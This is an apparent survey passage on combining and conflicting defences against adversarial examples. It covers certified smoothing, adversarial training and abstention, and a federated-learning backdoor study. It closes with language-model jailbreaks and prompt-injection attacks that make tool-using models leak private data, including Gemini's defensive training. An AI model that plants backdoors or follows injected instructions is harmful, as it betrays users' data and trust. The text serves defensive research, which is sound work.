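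The training attack was weak, using at most ten steps and eight noisy copies on CIFAR-10, and one or two steps and a single noisy copy on ImageNet. Weak training attacks were a serious problem for thermometer encoding and AdvRT, and testing with similarly weak attacks could hide it. Here a weak training attack can't inflate the certified accuracy, though it may lower it.

Applying one method after the other works less well, because the training has to target the system that the user will run. When Salman and colleagues gave f standard adversarial training and then smoothed it, they could certify noticeably fewer pictures at every radius.

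The certified accuracy is also low compared with the accuracy of empirical defences. An L-infinity change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an L2 length of 1.74, and certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.75 was 24%. For L-infinity changes of 2/255, certified accuracy was 68.2% and clean accuracy was 86.2%. Adversarial training alone reaches 73.71% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, though without a proof. Adversarial training therefore clearly improves smoothing, but the combination is better than adversarial training alone only for someone who needs the guarantee.

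### Certified accuracy since 2019

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) describes a smoothed system in which a diffusion model removes the added noise before classification. The system achieved better certified accuracy than any earlier defence for radii up to 2 on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. DiffPure uses the same kind of denoiser, but it lost much of its apparent robustness once attackers computed exact gradients. The smoothed system's certified accuracy doesn't depend on how well an attacker can compute gradients, because the proof applies to the denoiser and classifier together as one function.

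The denoiser still makes mistakes. If it estimates the noise ε as ε̂, the picture that reaches the classifier is

$$\hat{x}=x+\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$$

with ᾱ_t as in diffusion purification. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, applied adversarial training to this error. They looked for noise that, after denoising, makes the classifier's loss as large as possible, usually with a single gradient step, and trained the classifier on the result. On CIFAR-10, this added about 4 to 6 points at radii of 0.5 and above, compared with training on random noise. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 68% to 74% at a radius of 0.5 and from 59% to 64% at 1.0. The ImageNet test used only 100 pictures, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain, although there was some gain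 at all six radii.

*DiffSmooth* (2023) tests whether a diffusion purifier can improve smoothed classifiers that already have robust training. It purifies the image, then smooths around the result, and reports higher certified accuracy than eight baselines. Ensembles can help too. *CEAR* (2026) attributes its gain to ensemble members that fail together less often. In one comparison, the full method kept about 25% certified accuracy beyond a radius of 2.0, while a version without its diversity training fell to almost zero.

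Certification also takes less computation than it used to. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula, which makes certification nearly ten times faster and raises certified accuracy.

Some certificates don't require noisy copies of the input. If a two-class network's score f(x) can't change by more than K times the change in its input, its answer stays the same within a radius of |f(x)|/K. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 22.4%, far below the 64% of Hedayatnia's smoothed system, but its guarantee is certain. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42, with a clean accuracy of 92.7%.

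The CIFAR-10 figures also depend on generated training images. Adding them raised the certified accuracy of a network of fixed size from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 0.14, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 0.42. Certified accuracy is proven, so the improvement can't come from a weak attack.

### More data and better training

Adversarial training tends to overfit. Late in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combines three remedies.

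One is augmentation, which alters the training pictures. CutMix, the most effective kind they tried, replaces part of a picture with part of another. They also generated a million new pictures with a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. The remaining remedy, weight averaging, keeps a running average θ′ of the network's weights θ and uses it for classification:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

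With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand training steps.

Rebuffi and colleagues found that data augmentation helps adversarial training if combined with weight averaging, although earlier researchers had found that augmentation didn't help. Averaging works best when the networks being averaged are all good, and overfitting makes the later ones worse. Without averaging, MixUp, which blends pairs of pictures, had a lower best robust accuracy than ordinary cropping. But it stopped robust accuracy from falling late in training, and with averaging its robust accuracy was higher than cropping's.

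| Training method | Small network, L-infinity 8/255 | Large network, L-infinity 8/255 | Large network, L2 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with weight averaging | 54.44% | 57.14% | 74.50% |
| With CutMix | 57.50% | 60.07% | 76.66% |
| With generated pictures | 60.73% | 63.58% | 78.31% |
| With both | 60.73% | 64.20% | 80.38% |

Robust accuracy here is measured on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack combined with a further strong attack. The gains from CutMix and generated images overlap much more in some settings than in others. On the large network with the L-infinity budget, the separate gains sum to 9.4 points, but using both together gained 7.1. With the L2 budget, the separate gains sum to 6.0 points, and using both gained 5.9. On the small network, adding CutMix to generated images doesn't improve robust accuracy, though it raises clean accuracy from 85.97% to 87.33%.

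The improvements are much larger than the variation between training runs. The standard deviation was about 0.4 points across ten small networks trained without CutMix and about 0.2 across ten trained with it. The later conference paper, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), reports a similar gain of 2.87 points from augmentation without external data.

All these methods change only the training, so the finished network has the same layers and the same kind of gradients as the baseline, and classification takes no longer. Attacks that work well on ordinary adversarially trained networks should therefore work about equally well on these, which makes a false gain in robustness much less likely than with a new layer.

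More variety doesn't always help, though. AutoAugment and RandAugment, two automatic augmentation methods tuned for ordinary training, lowered robust accuracy. Images from two other generative models added only 1.1 and 1.6 points on the small network, while images from the diffusion model added 6.3.

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the new pictures are. For each of 10,000 pictures from each method, they found the closest match among the training set, the test set and the other new pictures combined. For CutMix, the closest match was a training picture 84% of the time and a test picture 4% of the time. For the diffusion model, the figures were 22% and 20%, so its pictures were much less like copies of the training set.

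A network also needs enough capacity to use the extra variety. With 500,000 additional real pictures, CutMix lowered the small network's robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised the large one's from 65.88% to 66.56%.

Bartoldson and colleagues later took the same approach much further to reach today's baseline. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), groups the advances into data, network design and training settings. Most of these advances improve the robust network instead of placing another defence around it.

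Data quality seems to matter outside adversarial training too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models against attackers with no access to the model. The attacks' average success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data, but some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets beat models trained on far more data. These attacks included masks and changes of style with no fixed budget, so the figures are only weak evidence about resistance to PGD.

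### Changes inside the network

Cihang Xie and colleagues noticed that small changes to a picture cause large, noisy changes in a network's internal signals. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019), they added blocks that smooth these signals. In the best version, each position in the network's internal map receives a weighted average of all positions, with the most similar ones counting most:

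$$y_i=\frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j w(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

Here x_i is the signal at position i, w measures similarity, and C makes the weights add up to 1. A shortcut adds the original signal back to preserve useful detail. The whole network is adversarially trained with the blocks in place.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 55.7% under a ten-step attack and 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack. The best earlier result for ten steps was 27.9%, but most of the improvement came from better adversarial training. The blocks added about 3 points to an otherwise similar network. The attacks were targeted, so they had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any error. However, the blocks have usable gradients, so an attacker can run PGD on the full network without approximation.

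MeanSparse makes a similar change after training. For a signal z with mean μ and standard deviation s, it computes

$$\tilde z=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |z-\mu|\le a\,s\\ z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a = 0.2, a signal of 2.1 becomes 2, while a signal of 2.5 is unchanged. An attacker who moves the signal from 1.9 to 2.1 therefore has no effect, because both values become 2. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%, a gain of 2.11 points, compared with 1.57 points on CIFAR-10.

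The evidence is weaker for MeanSparse than for feature denoising because MeanSparse has zero gradient inside the band, which can make gradient-based attacks fail even when adversarial examples exist. An attacker can work around the zero gradient with BPDA. A small real gain is plausible, but an attack that misses an extra 2% of pictures would produce the same result.

### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

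Clean accuracy is easier to improve. Take an ordinary classifier g, which is accurate but easy to fool, and an adversarially trained classifier r, and mix their class probabilities:

$$h(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,r(x),\qquad \tfrac12<\alpha<1$$

In the worst case, an attacker makes g completely certain of a wrong class. The mixture is still right if r prefers the correct class by a margin M large enough that αM > 1 − α, or

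$$M>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

r needs a margin of 0.67 when α = 0.6, but only 0.25 when α = 0.8. On a clean picture, g can correct r's mistakes when r is uncertain. Suppose r gives the right class a probability of 0.3 and a wrong class 0.5, while g gives them 0.95 and 0.02. With α = 0.6, the mixture gives the right class 0.56 and the wrong one 0.31.

In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), Bai, Anderson and colleagues added a small network that chooses α for each picture. Their system had 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy was about ten points higher than any model's then on the RobustBench CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

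*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that needs no further training. Robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The system uses only three parameters to adjust the robust classifier's scores and exaggerate this difference, then mixes the two classifiers' probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's robust accuracy under attacks designed for it was 0.87 points lower than the robust classifier's, while its clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher.

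Judged on robust accuracy alone, this combination fails, because it is slightly easier to fool than its strongest component. But on these figures it makes fewer mistakes overall unless attackers have altered more than about 90% of the pictures. For many users that would be a good trade, provided that a stronger attack doesn't widen the 0.87-point loss in robust accuracy.

### Letting the system abstain

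A system that can refuse to answer needs a different definition of robust accuracy. Suppose an attacker alters 100 pictures, and the system rejects 60, classifies 30 correctly and gets 10 wrong. It classified 30% of the pictures correctly, avoided a wrong answer on 90%, and was right on 75% of those it accepted. Only the 30% can be compared with the robust accuracy of a classifier that always answers.

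The 90% is the relevant figure if a refusal is harmless, for example because a person then checks the picture. But an attacker may want refusals, to stop the system from working. The figure also means little without the rejection rate on clean pictures, since a system that rejected everything would score 100%. Researchers therefore usually set the threshold so that the system still accepts, say, 99% of the clean pictures it classifies correctly.

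Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) trained a classifier to be unsure about attacked pictures in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. Standard adversarial training insists on the original label throughout the budget. Their method mixes the original label with a uniform distribution over the classes and gives the original label the weight

$$\lambda(\delta)=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

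With ρ = 10, changing a picture by half the budget reduces this weight to about 0.001, so the network learns to give each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1. The system then rejects pictures that it classifies with low confidence.

Training a network to become less confident as inputs move away from real pictures helps mainly against attacks it didn't train on. This rule extends naturally to larger changes and other norms, whereas training the network to keep the original label doesn't specify what it should do beyond the budget. Stutz and colleagues found that their method was more robust than standard adversarial training against several such attacks and had higher clean accuracy. They tested it with attacks that search for high confidence in a wrong class, because the system can easily reject an input designed only to cause an error.

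*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang et al., 2022) adds a second output to an adversarially trained network. This output estimates the probability the network assigns to the correct class, divided by the network's confidence in its own answer. Multiplying the estimate by that confidence should give the probability of the correct class, even though the system doesn't know which class is correct.

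If the network's confidence is 0.7 and its answer is right, the product is 0.7. If the answer is wrong, the product is at most 0.3, the most probability the correct class can have. A threshold of 0.5 on the product separates right from wrong answers perfectly whenever confidence is above 0.5 and the estimated ratio is exact. If the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1, confidence must be above 0.56. In practice a network has to learn the ratio, and an attacker can try to fool both outputs. Pang and colleagues report that adding the learned ratio still improved several kinds of adversarial training under adaptive attacks.

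Abstention can't make every attack harmless, because if a detector works against perturbations up to a given size, then a classifier exists that works against perturbations up to half that size. Abstention can still prevent errors that a system forced to answer would make.

### Two defences with opposite weaknesses

One combination that works comes from another field, federated learning, and stops attacks twice. In federated learning, many clients train copies of a shared model on their own data and send their model updates to a server, which combines them. A malicious client can use its updates to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a picture contains a certain trigger.

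Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, sort defences by how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones, a distance they call δ. One kind of defence discards or limits unusual updates, so it works when δ is above some value δ₁. The other kind removes backdoors by briefly retraining the combined model on clean data, which works when δ is below some value δ₂. An attacker who faces both can succeed only if

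$$\delta_2\le\delta\le\delta_1$$

If δ₂ is larger than δ₁, no such δ exists. Making the update less conspicuous helps it get past the filter but makes the backdoor easier to remove.

The test used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to 8 of them malicious. The attacker knew every honest update, the algorithm and its settings. Retraining alone, on 2,000 clean images, failed against a single malicious client.

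| Defence against unusual updates | Malicious clients needed to beat it alone | Malicious clients needed with retraining added |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 |
| Repeated median of means | 2 | 2 |

With eight malicious clients, the backdoor worked at least 98% of the time against each of the top three defences alone, but 14%, 27% and 36% of the time once retraining was added. The three pairings also worked when clients had different kinds of data, and on MNIST. Retraining didn't help median of means, so combining one defence of each kind works only if the filter stops every update that retraining can't clean up.

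An important weakness of these results is that Fenaux and colleagues attacked the pairs with methods designed for the filter. They argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the pair, because in both cases the attacker does best with the largest δ that gets through. But two updates of the same size may differ in how well they survive retraining, and an attacker could simulate the retraining to search for one that survives. Until someone tries this, the low success rates show only how well the pairs resist attacks designed for the filter.

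### What the successes share

Only Hammer and Anvil relies on defences that pull the attacker in opposite directions. The other successful combinations avoid overlap by having their components do different jobs. In a smoothed classifier, for instance, the noise provides the proof of robustness, and adversarial training makes the classifier's answers on noisy copies of an input agree.

Feature denoising and MeanSparse fit this description least well, since both try to weaken attacks that the network already resists. Their gains are small, roughly as expected when a single change to the image can beat both defences in a combination. CARSO seems to be an exception, because its purifier and classifier do different jobs and its reported gain is large, but nobody outside its team has confirmed that gain.

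Joint training alone doesn't explain the successes either. Salman's classifiers, feature denoising and the fixed crops of Yao and colleagues all gained from it, but thermometer encoding and AdvRT were also trained jointly and ended up weaker than adversarial training alone. In the three that gained, the training attack could follow useful gradients through the whole system. MeanSparse and MixedNUTS required no joint training.

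There is also a selection effect. Smoothing comes with a proof, and extra data leaves the network easy to test with attacks, so real gains and failures are both easy to recognise. Rebuffi and colleagues could see immediately that AutoAugment had made their network less robust. An input filter that reduced robustness just as much might have looked like an improvement until someone designed the right attack.

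## Can a defence against one threat weaken a defence against another?

Yes, and adversarial training is often one of the two defences involved. A classifier's owner may want it to resist several kinds of adversarial example, keep its training data private, carry proof of who built it, and treat groups of people equally. Each aim has its own defences, but most of them change the same network. Adversarial training almost completely erases one kind of ownership mark, and in a large test on language models it always reversed part of the benefit of earlier fairness training.

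### Training against several norms

Defences can conflict even when both threats are adversarial examples. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some tasks no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks.

In the example, the classes are +1 and −1, and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the class. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and a mean of +η for class +1 or −η for class −1. If there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02, each one carries almost no information about the class, but the sign of their sum gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

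An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature's mean from +0.02 to −0.02. This reduces the accuracy of the weak features' sum to 2.3% but barely moves the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can lower the average sum only from 200 to 198.

Using both kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the L-infinity attacker shifts the weak features of a +1 input, and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of a −1 input. Both inputs now have weak features typical of −1 and, usually, a strong feature of +1. They follow exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes swapped, and therefore

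$$\tfrac12\big(\text{error}_{L_\infty}+\text{error}_{L_1}\big)\ge\tfrac12$$

No classifier does better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical limit for L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

The conflict is much milder for real images. Tramèr and Boneh attacked every training image once for each norm, then trained either on the most damaging result or on all of them. On CIFAR-10 they allowed changes of up to 4/255 in L-infinity and 2000/255 in L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

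| Network trained against | Robust accuracy when the attacker may use either norm |
|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 53.1% |
| Both, all results | 59.4% |
| Both, most damaging result | 61.1% |

Joint training beat the better single-norm network by 8 points. The two single-norm networks had 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against the norms they had trained on, so if the two defences didn't conflict, one network could have reached 66.2% against either norm. The jointly trained network fell about 5 points short of that. An ensemble of the two single-norm networks doesn't avoid the shortfall, because it may resist neither norm.

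Training for three norms on MNIST went much worse, and the jointly trained network had only 52% accuracy under attacks that use no gradients. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. To resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, the network learned to ignore pixels below a threshold. L1 and L2 attackers can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient for a black pixel is zero, so the training attacks didn't find these changes. The defence against L-infinity changes had masked the gradients that training needed for the other two norms. Networks trained on L1 or L2 attacks alone seemed genuinely robust to them.

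An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example by using half the L-infinity budget and half the permitted rotation. A CIFAR-10 network trained against both had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind for each picture and 56.0% when it could mix them. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes did less damage, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits a proof that mixing two norms gives no advantage against a linear classifier.

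Running one attack per norm also multiplies the computation needed for training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced a single attack, MSD, that considers a step in each norm and takes the one that raises the loss most. Based on its comparison with Tramèr and Boneh's networks, the paper also warns that such tests need many random restarts and a broad set of attacks. Very large networks may not need all of this training, since Wang and colleagues' ImageNet network was trained on L-infinity attacks and resists L2 attacks almost as well, though not L1 attacks.

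### Ownership marks and differential privacy

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, paired each of three ways of proving ownership with adversarial training and with differential privacy. They trained more than 1,000 networks, including ten for each pairing on each dataset.

To watermark a network, the owner adds 100 unrelated pictures with random labels to the training data, such as traffic signs for a CIFAR-10 network. The network memorises them, and a suspect network that gives the same odd answers is probably a copy. To protect a dataset with radioactive data, the owner makes invisible changes to a tenth of the pictures. A network trained on them later has a lower loss on the marked versions than on the originals. Dataset inference compares how far the owner's training pictures and other pictures lie from the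 suspect network's decision boundaries, and it needs no mark.

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can influence the finished network by capping each record's gradient and adding noise during training. At the setting Szyller and Asokan used, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 20, apart from a tiny probability of failure.

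| Ownership method on CIFAR-10 | Alone | With adversarial training | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark (share of odd labels reproduced) | 97% | 97% | 12% |
| Radioactive data (loss difference) | 0.202 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| Dataset inference | Works | Works | Works |

Differential privacy destroyed the watermark, since 12% accuracy on it is close to guessing among ten classes. A watermark requires the network to memorise a few unusual pictures, which differential privacy is designed to prevent. Radioactive data survived because its marks all push the network in a few shared directions, so it depends little on any single picture. Differential privacy also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to only 38% in this test.

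Adversarial training had the opposite effect on the two marks. A radioactive mark is a small, calculated change to a picture, much like an adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore such changes, so the mark disappears.

Adversarial training did not stop the network from memorising the watermark pictures, but adding the watermark made the network less robust. Robust accuracy fell from 82% to 65% on CIFAR-10 and from 69% to 51% on Fashion-MNIST. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the network represents the watermark pictures much like ordinary ones, and that their random labels therefore create pockets of wrong answers that an attacker can easily reach. Later papers cite this experiment as evidence that adversarial training suppresses watermarks, which its figures contradict.

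The size of the loss is uncertain because the test attack must have been weak. Szyller and Asokan give a budget of 10/255. A small network with 82% accuracy at that budget would be far more robust than the best CIFAR-10 classifier today, which has about 75% at 8/255. Some of the 17-point drop could have occurred because the watermark made the network easier for this particular attack to fool.

Weakening one protection to help the other didn't produce a useful compromise. A second fix, training on the watermark pictures separately without adversarial training, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 65% to 69% and lowered watermark accuracy to 90%. The same separation worked much better with differential privacy, raising watermark accuracy from 12% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and restoring it fully on the two simpler datasets. The privacy guarantee then no longer covers the watermark pictures,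 which may be acceptable if they contain nothing private.

Dataset inference did not conflict with either defence, but it has a serious fault. It sometimes wrongly identifies a network as stolen because that network was trained on similar data.

These conflicts matter most when different companies supply the data, train the model and provide the finished product. A company that buys radioactive data and trains on it adversarially would erase the seller's mark, perhaps without knowing it was there.

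### Privacy leaks and unequal protection

Adversarial training can also make a network reveal more about its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, for example whether a patient's scan helped train a medical classifier. The attack works when the network behaves differently on training records and new ones. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) name overfitting and memorisation as two main causes of such side effects.

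Adversarial training tends to overfit, which can make this difference larger. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, but the best had only 61.1% robust accuracy on new pictures. Suppose an attacker has equal numbers of training pictures and new ones, and guesses "training picture" whenever the network withstands an attack. If the network withstands the attack on every training picture, the attacker is right about all of those and 39% of the new ones, or about 69% overall. With an ordinary network that has 95.7% clean accuracy, an attacker who guesses "training picture" whenever the network classifies the unaltered picture correctly would be right at most 52% of the time.

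Differential privacy would counter this leak, but it is hard to combine with adversarial training. Hayes and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained with both performed worse on new data, according to *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2025). Other teams have since improved the trade-off by changing the training objective or starting from a network trained on public data.

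Fairness training can conflict with adversarial training because adversarial training pushes decision boundaries away from the training data, while fairness training may bring them closer. Adversarial training can also widen accuracy gaps between groups when the data contains few examples of some groups. Many proposed remedies give those groups more weight during training.

### A rule for predicting conflicts

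Testing every pair of defences takes a lot of computation, so Duddu and colleagues proposed a rule that requires no experiments. It depends on whether each defence acts before training (by changing the data), during training, or afterwards. For two defences in the order they are applied, the rule works as follows:

1. If both act at the same stage, they conflict when the second changes the whole network or the whole dataset, because it may overwrite the first. Otherwise they are compatible.
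2. If they act at different stages, they are compatible unless the first relies on a weakness that the second removes.

A watermark is a backdoor that the model's owner plants on purpose, so any later defence that removes backdoors should remove the watermark too. In one test, brief retraining on clean pictures cut a watermark's accuracy from 99.9% to 10.2%. The same method removed attackers' backdoors in Hammer and Anvil.

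The rule correctly predicted seven of eight results from earlier papers, but Duddu and colleagues had used earlier work to design it. They then tested 30 new pairs on two small image datasets. The rule was right about 27, while a simpler rule that allows any two defences from different stages was right about 18.

The 27 correct answers out of 30 make the rule look better than it is, because always predicting "compatible" would have been right 22 times. The rule correctly predicted only five of the eight conflicts, and all five paired a watermark with a defence that removes backdoors. Duddu and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs. This was 81%, and rose to 86% when they resolved one of the missed conflicts by adjusting the defences' settings.

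Only three of the new pairs included adversarial training, and the rule was wrong about one of them. The second defence in that pair removes backdoors by pruning, which deletes some of the network's weights. Adversarial training doesn't rely on a backdoor, so the rule predicted no conflict. But pruning reduced robust accuracy from 77% to 46% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37% to 0% on a dataset of faces, and no change of settings fixed this. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the weights that store backdoors overlap with those that provide robustness.

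Waheed and colleagues' Amulet library makes it easier to run the experiments that such a rule is meant to avoid. Its common interface covers attacks, defences and measurements for eight risks, including evasion, data poisoning, model theft, four kinds of privacy attack and discrimination. For example, a researcher can train a network adversarially and then run a membership inference attack on it without rewriting either method. None of the 11 earlier libraries that Waheed and colleagues surveyed covered security, privacy and fairness together. They also extended Amulet to text and used it with a language model of three billion parameters.

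### Combinations of more than two defences

For three or more defences, Duddu and colleagues apply their rule to each pair and predict a conflict if any pair conflicts. They tested a few combinations of three, and some kept all their protections. On Fashion-MNIST, brief retraining to remove backdoors worked well alongside a method for explaining predictions and a watermark added to the network's answers. When adversarial training replaced the retraining, the network remained robust and the watermark still worked, but the explanations had an error of 0.96, compared with 0.12 when the explanation method was used alone. Checking pairs would miss any conflict that arises only when three or more defences are combined.

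*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs such combinations automatically. The researchers began with 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code and others wouldn't run or didn't fit the system, which left 11 to test. They built more than 700 combinations from these, some with five or more defences, and tested them with one small network design on CIFAR-10.

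The interaction between two defences sometimes depended on a third. Removing outliers from the training data and adding a watermark worked equally well in either order when no other defence was present. With adversarial training added, watermark accuracy was more than 5 points higher when outliers were removed first.

The effect of combining defences also depended on when each was applied. Removing outliers before adversarial training improved both defences, but pruning the network afterwards to remove backdoors reduced its robustness, as Duddu and colleagues had found. Defences that act before or during training affected others in over 95% of combinations.

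Sharma and colleagues found that adversarial training conflicted with both dataset inference and explanations, where earlier studies had found no conflict. The studies used different versions of some defences, so both results may be correct in their own settings.

Many of Landseer's smaller effects may be noise. Sharma and colleagues count any change above 2% as interference, but they allow 3% for normal variation between runs when checking whether a defence reproduces its published results. In one combination of five defences, adding dataset inference or an explanation method seemed to raise robust accuracy by more than 5 points. Both methods normally leave the network unchanged, so it is hard to see how either could make it more robust.

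They also report that adding a second robustness defence after adversarial training substantially raised robust accuracy. They measured this on a set of adversarial examples and describe no attack designed for the pair, so the result is little evidence of how the pair would perform against an adaptive attacker.

### Defences applied in sequence to language models

Developers often add defences to a language model one at a time, as new problems appear. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how adding a defence affects an earlier one. The study used six models with about one to eight billion parameters, small by current standards, and two defences each for safety, privacy and fairness. The researchers applied every ordered pair of defences with different aims to each model, giving 144 sequences.

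One of the safety defences, CAT, is a form of adversarial training that alters the numbers representing a harmful request inside the model and trains the model to respond safely anyway. The other, DPO, trains the model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The privacy defences make the model forget certain facts, and the fairness defences weaken its preference for stereotypes.

Let S be the risk that the first defence targets, measured in the original model M₀, after the first defence (M₁) and after the second (M₂). The share of the first defence's benefit that the second reverses is

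$$\frac{S(M_2)-S(M_1)}{S(M_0)-S(M_1)}$$

On the smallest model, a fairness defence called Unbias lowered the fairness risk from 0.312 to 0.113. CAT then raised it to 0.232, undoing 60% of the reduction.

In 57 of the 144 sequences, the second defence reduced its own target risk but increased the risk that the first defence targeted. This happened in 30 of the 48 sequences that began with fairness, 18 of the 48 that began with safety, and 9 of the 48 that began with privacy. CAT was the most consistent cause. When applied after either fairness defence, it reversed between 19% and 72% of that defence's benefit on all six models. DPO increased the fairness risk in only 5 of the same 12 combinations of fairness defence and model. However, CAT's learning rate was 200 times DPO's, so the difference may come partly from larger changes to the model.

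On four of the six models, applying CAT before Unbias gave lower safety and fairness risks than the opposite order. On the other two, the fairness risk was less than half as high, but the rate of harmful answers was at most 3 percentage points higher. A developer who needs both protections could therefore benefit considerably from choosing the order carefully.

To look for a cause, Meng and colleagues compared the models' internal signals. For each risk, they found a direction that separates risky examples from harmless ones, such as stereotypical sentences from anti-stereotypical ones. They then checked that the first defence worked partly by shifting signals along this direction, by undoing the shift and seeing whether the risk rose. If the first defence shifts the signals by a and the second by b, their compatibility is

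$$\frac{\sum ab}{\sum a^2}$$

with sums over the test examples and the relevant layers. If the first defence moves every signal by −2 and the second moves it back by 1, the result is −0.5, meaning that the second has undone half of the shift.

In the 11 sequences selected for this calculation, the result was negative in all eight where the earlier protection had weakened and positive in the other three. But its size poorly predicted how much protection was lost. A value of −0.05 went with a 70% loss of the earlier benefit, and −1.32 with a loss of only 4.5%. Opposing shifts may therefore be one cause of conflict, but they don't explain how severe it is.

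Meng and colleagues propose a repair that penalises the second defence's training whenever it pushes signals back against the first defence's shift. Movement in the same direction as the shift, or at right angles to it, carries no penalty. In all six conflicting sequences they tested, the repair stopped the earlier protection from weakening, and the second defence kept at least 96.9% of its benefit. For example, when CAT followed Unbias on the largest Qwen model, the repair cut the share of the fairness benefit that was reversed from 53% to slightly below zero. They compared the repair only with plain sequential training, so it may be no better than a simpler remedy, such as continuing to train on some of the first defence's data.

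They also trained each sequence only once, so the count of 57 conflicts might change with different random seeds. In 19 of the 57, the second defence reversed less than 5% of the earlier benefit, which could easily be chance. CAT's effect on fairness is more convincing, because it was at least 19% in all 12 sequences.

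## Do the same difficulties appear in language models?

Language models have largely the same difficulties. A defence often looks strong until someone designs an attack specifically against that defence, and adding layers of defence reduces successful attacks by much less than multiplying the layers' failure rates would suggest. But companies run many of their models on their own servers, so they can use layers to make attacks slow and expensive even when they can't prevent them.

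### Text has no perturbation budget

An image attack can change a colour value by a tiny amount. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attacker can only swap one token for another, which may change the meaning. Gradients are therefore a poor guide to which swap will work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable and reports that human attackers often do better than automated methods.

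Researchers also have no agreed limit on how much an attacker can change the text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse, and it can have any length and wording. The instructions that a prompt injection hides in an email or document can also vary freely. Neither has to stay close to an original text, so researchers can't define robust accuracy as they do for images. Instead, they usually report how often an attack succeeds after a given amount of effort.

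Whether an attack succeeds depends on the content or effects of the model's answer, and for jailbreaks another language model usually judges this. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) sent thousands of requests twice each to the same automatic grader, and the verdict changed 4.7% of the time.

### Adversarial training on text and on activations

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used adversarial training to protect Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection. The researchers first generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email. They then ran automated attacks to find inserted instructions that made the model leak private information. Finally, they trained the model on the successful attacks, each paired with a response that does what the user asked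 and ignores the inserted instruction.

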